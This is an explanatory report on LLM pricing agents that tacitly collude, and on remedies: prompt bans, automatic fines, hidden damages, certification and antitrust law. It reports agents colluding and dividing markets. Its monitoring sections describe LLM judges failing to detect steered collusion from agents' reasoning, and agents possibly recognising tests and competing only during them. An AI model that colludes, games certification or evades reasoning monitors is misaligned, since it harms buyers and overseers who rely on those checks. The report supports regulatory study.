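In OpenAI's preliminary tests, product instructions and software together made break-ins by its agents much rarer. For agents that set prices, the simplest such safeguard is a sentence in the prompt that forbids collusion. Experiments suggest that this helps with some models, has no effect on others and can raise prices. Measures that make collusion less profitable have worked better, but researchers have tested them only in small simulated markets.

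### A written ban and automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) returned to the market in which two firms can each make the same two products but tend to divide them, one per firm. They paired three models with themselves and with each other, and ran 90 games with no rule, 90 with a ban on collusion and market division written into the prompt, and 90 with automatic sanctions.

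An ordinary program checked the public record of quantities every round and imposed the sanctions. It looked for products dominated by one firm, firms that concentrated on one product, sudden changes in the same direction, and quantities that stayed suspiciously alike. A firm that crossed a threshold got a warning. If the pattern continued, the program fined the firm 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. In the worst cases it shut the firm out of the market for several rounds. Two rounds of more competitive output earned a credit that lowered the fine by one step. The agents read a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover, but the program never altered their decisions.

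Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence:

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from collusion

With the costs in the original version of this game, a firm earns $1,800 a round if the two firms divide the products and $1,444 if they compete, so collusion earns it an extra $356. A fine of 35% takes $630 of the $1,800, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least 57% of rounds. With a fine of 100%, that threshold falls to 20%.

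| Condition | Average collusion tier (0 to 4) | Games in the most severe tier | Largest share of a firm's output in one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50% | 82% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% | 81% |
| Automatic sanctions | 1.82 | 6% | 67% |

The tiers measure how far the firms specialise and dominate products compared with normal competition. The last column is a rough conversion of the specialisation measure, again using the original costs. Under competition, the share would be 64%.

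The sanctions lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 games had at least one sanction, so the sanctions did not work by threat alone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a ban fails because breaking it carries no penalty, while dividing the market is profitable in every round. The averages fit that explanation, but the models reacted differently to the ban, which lowered Grok-4 Fast's tier from 3.20 to 2.40 and raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Each figure is based on 15 games.

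It is less clear that buyers gained much from the sanctions, because the program penalised the same features that define the tiers. Suppose both firms made 18% less of everything than under competition. The price would rise from $63.33 to the monopoly price of $70, and each firm would earn about $1,582. But their market shares would stay the same, so the tier would be 0. The program might detect a sudden joint cut, but probably not a gradual one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds. The notices may also have helped by telling agents what to change, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fines.

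### Hidden damages and a third seller

Garra tested three measures in the two-seller pricing market with DeepSeek-V3.1. One was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. Another left the prompt alone and reduced the profit that each agent saw:

profit shown = actual profit − φ × X

Here X is the overcharge a seller has built up by pricing above the competitive level, and φ (phi) is the chance of detection, which rises with the average market price. If X is $40 and φ is 5%, the agent sees $2 less profit that round. Nobody told the agents about the formula, and their plans showed no clear sign that they had noticed a penalty. The third measure added a seller that charged a random price around $1.47.

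With the profit prompt, prices averaged $1.73 without a measure, $1.58 with the warning and $1.51 with hidden damages, close to the competitive price of $1.47. The extra seller had the largest effect. It lowered the competitive price to about $1.38, and the two agents charged even less, averaging $1.33. This agrees with Calvano and colleagues' finding that an unpredictable entrant disrupted collusion more than anything else they tried.

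Hidden damages cost the sellers 4.7% of their profit with the profit prompt and 1.6% with the undercutting prompt. The average price with the undercutting prompt was already below the competitive level, so the penalties presumably fell on the two runs in seven that ended above it. The extra seller cost the agents more because it pushed prices below the competitive level. It would be hard to copy in practice, because someone would have to run a real business selling at random prices.

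Seven runs for each measure and prompt are too few to be sure that damages work better than a warning. The formula also relies on the exact competitive price, which a regulator could only estimate. If the estimate were too low, honest competitors would pay damages.

### A ban that raised prices

A ban can backfire if the agent understands it poorly. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in the same two-seller market with a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 20 runs of 300 rounds for each prompt.

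| Instruction or change | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit but avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |
| Maximise profit, with altered internal activity | $1.49 | 0.01 |

Agents told to avoid collusion charged more, on average, than agents told to collude. Their Δ was low only because many prices were so high that customers left. Anyone who checked only profits would have cleared both cases in the last two rows, where Δ is the same but customers pay 58 cents more in one than in the other.

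The longer prompts may have confused a small model. The same experiments found that a ban worked better with GPT-5.4, so bans may become more useful as models improve. Fines of a few per cent of the sellers' profit, imposed by another copy of the model acting as a "warden", reduced Δ only from 0.44 to 0.39. The much larger fines tested by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had a clear effect, which suggests that the size of the fine matters, though the markets and models also differed.

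### Reading an agent's reasoning

A regulator, or the company that runs an agent, could look for collusion in the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. The experiment behind the last row of the table suggests that this can fail badly. The researchers replayed ten games from every round and identified the 50 moments after which profits rose most and the 50 after which they fell most. They compared the model's internal activity at the two sets of moments and calculated a "steering vector", an adjustment they could add to or subtract from that activity while the model was writing.

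Δ ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the strength and direction of the adjustment. Yet a model that read the agents' reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. None of the seven models the researchers tried as judges tracked the change in behaviour.

However, the judges had to say whether the agent was "colluding with the other agent", and the two agents had never exchanged a message. So a judge could read that an agent planned to match its rival's price and still reasonably answer no. An altered model may also describe its decisions less accurately than an ordinary one.

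*Faithful yet Collusive* tested nine models without altering them. For each pair of sellers, a language model listed the causes that the agents mentioned, such as a link from the rival's price to their own. Statistical tests on the market record then showed which links actually predicted later prices, sales and profits. The score for how well the two sets agree simplifies to

score = J/2 + φ/3 + 1/6

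J is the share of all links that appear in both the reasoning and the behaviour, and φ is the share of those common links that run in the same direction in each. If two of five links are common, and those two run in the same direction, the score is 0.70.

Across the nine models, there was no clear relation between reasoning score and collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most, with a Δ of 0.98, and had a reasoning score of 0.68. GPT-5 had the highest reasoning score, 0.94, and a Δ of 0.56. With three sellers, Δ fell to 0.36 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.27 for GPT-5, and it was still not possible to tell from the reasoning scores which models kept prices high.

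A person who read the agents' reasoning would have found evidence of some of the collusion. The researchers also compared the attitude that agents expressed with how they priced, and the two Claude models were the most consistent. They wrote that they meant to cooperate, and then did. The study therefore shows that an agent's reasoning can be accurate even when its behaviour is not competitive, which is a weaker claim than that monitoring cannot detect collusion.

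False alarms are another problem. In Tran and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, but most of its sessions never reached cartel-like prices. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence about a trade, below internal logs, reruns of the decision and records held by an outside party.

Messages are stronger evidence than agents' private reasoning because they can change what a rival does, and because a court deciding whether there was an agreement needs to know what the parties told each other. Messages can still mislead, as Fable 5's written refusal to join a cartel did. Outcome tests can detect high prices whatever the agents write, but they can't establish why prices are high. A sensible investigation would use reasoning for leads, messages as evidence of an agreement, and prices to measure the harm. For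 sellers that never exchange messages, it would also need to force a price cut.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that companies should have to show that an agent competes before they let it make market decisions. The tests would be secret and change often, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. They would pit the agent against copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors, and measure prices and profits. A certificate would apply to one prompt, and any change to the instructions or the model would void it.

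Tran and Yu's results support such a strict rule. When they added a reference price to the prompts of 19 trained agents, 12 kept to that price instead of the one they had learned. One agent had learned to add 50 cents to its cost. When the researchers multiplied all the amounts by ten, it still added only 50 cents, so it charged $10.50 in a market where the competitive price was $14.73. A test in dollars might therefore reveal little about how an agent would price in yen.

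Certificates would also go out of date quickly. Ren and colleagues note that developers update the models they host, so the version a company tested may not be the one it is running. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 behaved in opposite ways in Vending-Bench Arena, so a result for one version is a poor guide to the next. An agent might also recognise the test and compete only during it, as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions during laboratory tests. The proposal suggests checking the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the test, but doesn't test whether that would work for pricing agents.

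According to Ren and colleagues, EU rules already require investment firms to test trading algorithms before deployment, monitor them in real time and keep records. US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, but the new guidance does not cover AI agents. In Brazil, two members of the competition authority's staff simulated pricing agents in English and Portuguese to see which conditions lead to collusion. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann present such simulations as a tool that regulators could use without access to a company's own system.

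*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) proposes that companies also disclose their prompts. In its simulation, two Gemini agents divided two products between them after two rounds when the prompt stressed efficiency, and began to specialise after five rounds when it urged them to dominate the market. Each version ran for only ten rounds, so the difference in speed may be chance. Disclosure would help an investigator rerun an agent under the same instructions. But the ban that raised prices shows that a prompt alone is a poor predictor of them.

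### What counts as an agreement

US and EU competition law treats a price floor that agents negotiate very differently from a high price that they reach by watching each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, which *Operational Agency* (2026) describes as a "meeting of the minds" among competitors. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Neither rule prohibits high prices as such. In 1993 the US Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful", and EU courts accept that companies may adapt to what they see their rivals doing.

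If the auction sellers that proposed minimum prices of $102 and $110 had worked for real competitors, and a court had attributed their messages to those companies, an accepted proposal would have been ordinary price-fixing. Opus 5's reasoning that splitting products with its rivals would avoid the problem was wrong, because US law treats an agreement between competitors to divide a market as severely as one to fix prices. Even a refused offer carries some risk, since the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated invitations to fix prices as an unfair method of competition.

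Under EU law, a company can be found to have colluded even if it never replied to a proposal to collude. In the *Eturas* case, a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. If an AI agent reads a rival's proposal for a price floor and raises its price without objecting to it or reporting it, its company could face a similar presumption.

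By contrast, two companies would probably break neither rule if their agents settled on high prices independently, as the GPT-4 sellers did in Fish and colleagues' experiment. The difference is hard to justify to customers, who pay the same either way.

### Who is liable for an agent's agreement

The company that uses the agent is the obvious party to hold liable. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that it may be impossible to attribute intent in the traditional sense to an AI agent. This is a serious obstacle in criminal cases, where prosecutors have to prove a state of mind, but it matters less in civil cases, which depend mainly on whether there was an agreement.

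Companies have long been liable for employees who break competition law. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's conviction over a boycott that its purchasing agent had joined against instructions. By analogy, forbidding collusion in an AI agent's prompt would not necessarily protect a company if the agent colluded anyway. It is uncertain whether US courts will extend the rule from employees to software.

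The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under a company's control, and hold the company liable for what the algorithm does. According to Ren and colleagues, the EU's markets regulator also holds financial firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others.

A supplier may also be liable if it helps competitors coordinate, for example by tuning their instructions together, as the editor did in Tian's experiment. Merely selling them the same model would be much weaker grounds for liability, because using a common tool is not enough to establish an agreement.

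### RealPage and laws on pricing software

RealPage, a US company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in 2024. According to Jain and Kiran, the plaintiffs alleged that the software let landlords share sensitive rent data and align their prices, and that this raised rents for millions of tenants.

When competitors collude through a shared supplier, lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. *Operational Agency* explains that it is difficult to prove an agreement among landlords who each handed their pricing to RealPage's system. Each may have signed a contract with RealPage without ever dealing with another landlord. The case would be much stronger with evidence that the landlords gave RealPage private data because they expected their competitors to do the same.

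In November 2025 the US Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, train its models on such data only when it was at least a year old, and accept a monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing. These terms would do little about language models acting as sellers, because in simulations they kept prices high using only a rival's public prices.

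US courts have been cautious when competitors have not pooled private data. In March 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department intervened in a case about hotel prices to argue that companies "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws". But in August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. It held that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each choosing to license the same pricing software.

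Some states have gone further. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect at the start of 2026, covers pricing software that two or more companies use and that draws on competitors' data. The law prohibits using such software as part of a conspiracy and coercing others to adopt the software's recommendations. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that rule out independent action. If two sellers separately use the same language model, the model might meet the law's definition of shared software, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

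A narrower New York law, due to take effect in December 2025, targets software that coordinates residential rents. It applies to landlords who knew, or recklessly ignored, that the software was coordinating prices. It comes closer than California's law to covering tacit collusion, though only in housing, because it targets coordination through software rather than a proven agreement between landlords. RealPage sued to block the New York law on free-speech grounds.

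### Should tacit collusion between agents be illegal?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that courts have tolerated tacit collusion among people because it is hard to sustain without talking and hard to distinguish from independent decisions. If AI agents could sustain it reliably, it would do more harm and leave no evidence of an agreement. The paper therefore proposes extending the law by presuming that a company using reasoning agents intends to collude and requiring it to prove otherwise.

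The experiments support only part of this argument. Pairs of language-model sellers often keep prices high, but prices usually fall back towards competitive levels as more sellers join, and most of the models tested did not punish price cuts. A presumption that every reasoning agent colludes would therefore apply to many that don't.

The strongest objection to a ban is that collusion and competition can involve the same action. A seller may cut its price to punish a rival or to keep its customers, so a rule against responding to rivals would also prohibit much ordinary competition. A limit on prices would avoid that problem, but it could penalize sellers whose prices are high for innocent reasons, such as rising costs or loyal customers.

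Software removes one traditional objection, that courts could not design a workable order. A judge can hardly tell a manager to forget what a competitor charges, but a company can replace or retrain an agent, and an expert can test the agent before and after the change by rerunning it with a forced price cut. Tran and Yu point out that this test needs a copy of the market, which for a real company would mean building a simulation and defending it in court.

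A duty to test agents, with an order to fix those that fail, therefore seems easier to justify than damages for high prices alone. Two copies of a model that independently arrive at the same high price would still be a difficult case. If a tester forced one copy to cut its price, the other would not punish it, so the test would find no punishment to stop. A test of prices alone would flag both copies, but it would also flag a seller that had misjudged its market.
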